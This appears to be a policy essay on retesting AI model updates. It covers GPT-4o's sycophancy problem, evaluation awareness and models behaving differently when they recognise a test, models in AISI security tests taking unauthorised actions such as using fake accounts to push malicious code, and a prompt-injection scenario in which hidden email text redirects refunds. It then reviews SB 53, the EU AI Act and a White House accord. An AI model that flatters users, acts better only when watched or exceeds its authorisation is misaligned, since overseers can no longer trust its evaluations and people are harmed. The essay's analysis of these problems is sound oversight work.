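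Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version before release.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it explained too little in the release notes about what had changed. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. An operator needs the same information about the models its agents run on.

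### When a model recognises a test

Unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers had to program to recognise a laboratory test, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This can happen because its training data describe many tests, and because test tasks often look artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Shown one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial model families studied, the newest model did best. The experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but not how often they think about this unprompted or whether it changes what they do.

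If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, a comparison between versions can mislead. Suppose a shop's agent skips an identity check in 5% of requests, but never when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 40% of test tasks and the new one 80%. The new version looks better in the shop's tests, where the share of skipped checks falls from 3% to 1%, but both versions still skip 5% with real customers.

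Researchers disagree about how often AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of the records, Anthropic linked a substantive choice by the model to treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Kaplan, by contrast, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Kaplan's own most test-like questions showed no less drift than his others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that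 safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Models took unauthorised actions against real people during security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Newer models behaved much better in later tests. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

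*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The investigation found that models often justify this conclusion badly, so a model could wrongly decide that real people are simulated too. An operator should therefore treat a failure as real and be more cautious about relying on a pass.

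Realistic tasks make it harder for a model to recognise a test. The shop can use real emails with the names changed, including badly written ones, and compare test results with a random sample of live requests. The EvalDetectBench software is open, so a technically capable operator could also use it to find which of its tests a model recognises most easily. But AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whatever the model does, and the isolation this requires, such as a payment account that moves no money, may reveal the test.

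### What obliges developers to test again

A provider can test a model more deeply than its customers can. Most rules that might require such testing after an update let the provider decide whether the update is large enough for them to apply.

| Source of the duty | Binding? | What calls for a new assessment | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Voluntary, but California requires large developers to follow the ones they publish | Mainly a rise in dangerous capabilities | The developer |
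| California's SB 53 | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer, by a method it must publish |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, and companies choose whether to sign the code | A change that undermines the earlier finding that risks are acceptable | The provider, but the European Commission can check |
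| White House accord | No | Nothing specific to updates in the commitments with dates | – |

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since revised, also required a new assessment once six months of further training had accumulated, which is useful for catching small changes that add up. Capability thresholds would probably not have caught the GPT-4o update, which changed how the model treated people more than what it could do.

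Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

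California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a substantially modified frontier model. A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not prescribe any particular test. It limits "catastrophic risk" to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the term would not cover a model that starts refunding the wrong customers. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the annual third-party audits in an earlier bill. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

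The California law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later modifications. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes later training stages. Some very capable models may therefore fall outside the law's reporting duty. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

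The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the 2025 code of practice agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model. They must revise the report if further training, new tools or an incident undermines its conclusions. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the revision before releasing the changed model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the four arrangements, only the EU's lets a public authority test an updated model without the provider's agreement.

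SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

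The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim is relevant to agents, but an auditor could review the controls once a year without testing any particular update. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it is considering making the accord binding. If it does, the text will need more detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) identified underspecified commitments as a problem in the companies' 2023 promises.

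### Who can run an outside test

The evaluators with the deepest access work by agreement with the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Such evaluators could examine an update before customers receive it, and customers could use the findings if the company let the evaluators publish enough of them.

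None of the four arrangements gives a deploying business the right to have a model update tested. Under the AI Act, a business that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model is entitled to up-to-date documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. It can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the provider has broken the rules, but the office does not have to run a test in response.

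The business can hire a private laboratory to test the finished agent. The laboratory needs no special permission to send the agent tasks and grade the results, though it should check the provider's terms of use. It cannot inspect the model's internal workings, so it might have missed the change that reasoning concealed in Kaplan's experiment unless it also tested with reasoning off. It is also uncertain how good the laboratories are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is reasonable. The accord's published deadlines include no step comparable to the one in type approval, where an authority designates the technical services.

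### Whether every model update needs a new test

The GPT-4o case supports testing every update. OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Research on fine-tuning also supports testing every update. Kaplan cites Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A provider cannot reliably predict which of its customers' tasks a change will affect, and it may not know what those tasks are.

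The argument against testing every update before redeployment is that it delays repairs. Suppose attackers discover that hidden text in an email can make many companies' agents send refunds to the wrong account, and the provider has a fix. If each company spends two weeks testing the fix, the attackers have two more weeks. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on that Sunday night was also an update, and delaying it for a full set of tests would have prolonged the harm. Thousands of businesses would also pay to repeat similar tests.

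One middle position is for the provider to test general behaviour once and publish the results, while each operator tests only its own tasks. This avoids much duplication, but operators have to trust results they cannot check. Another is to give every update a short test and reserve the full set of tests for large ones. Somebody then has to judge which updates are large, and OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update. A third is to install urgent fixes immediately but reduce the agent's permissions until the fixes have been tested. For example, the shop could accept the email fix the same day and have staff approve every refund until the tests finish.

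How much testing delays an update depends mostly on the kind of test. Automated tests can run in parallel and finish within hours. If each run costs $1, running each version 340 times costs $680. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and at that pace the shop would spend about $3,400 a year to guard against a fault that could add 500 failed requests a week. The shop has little reason to skip this test for any planned update. An outside assessment like METR's takes much more skilled work, so requiring one for every update would hold up useful fixes. It makes more sense when a model gains new capabilities, when an agent gets wider permissions, or when many small updates have accumulated since the last assessment.
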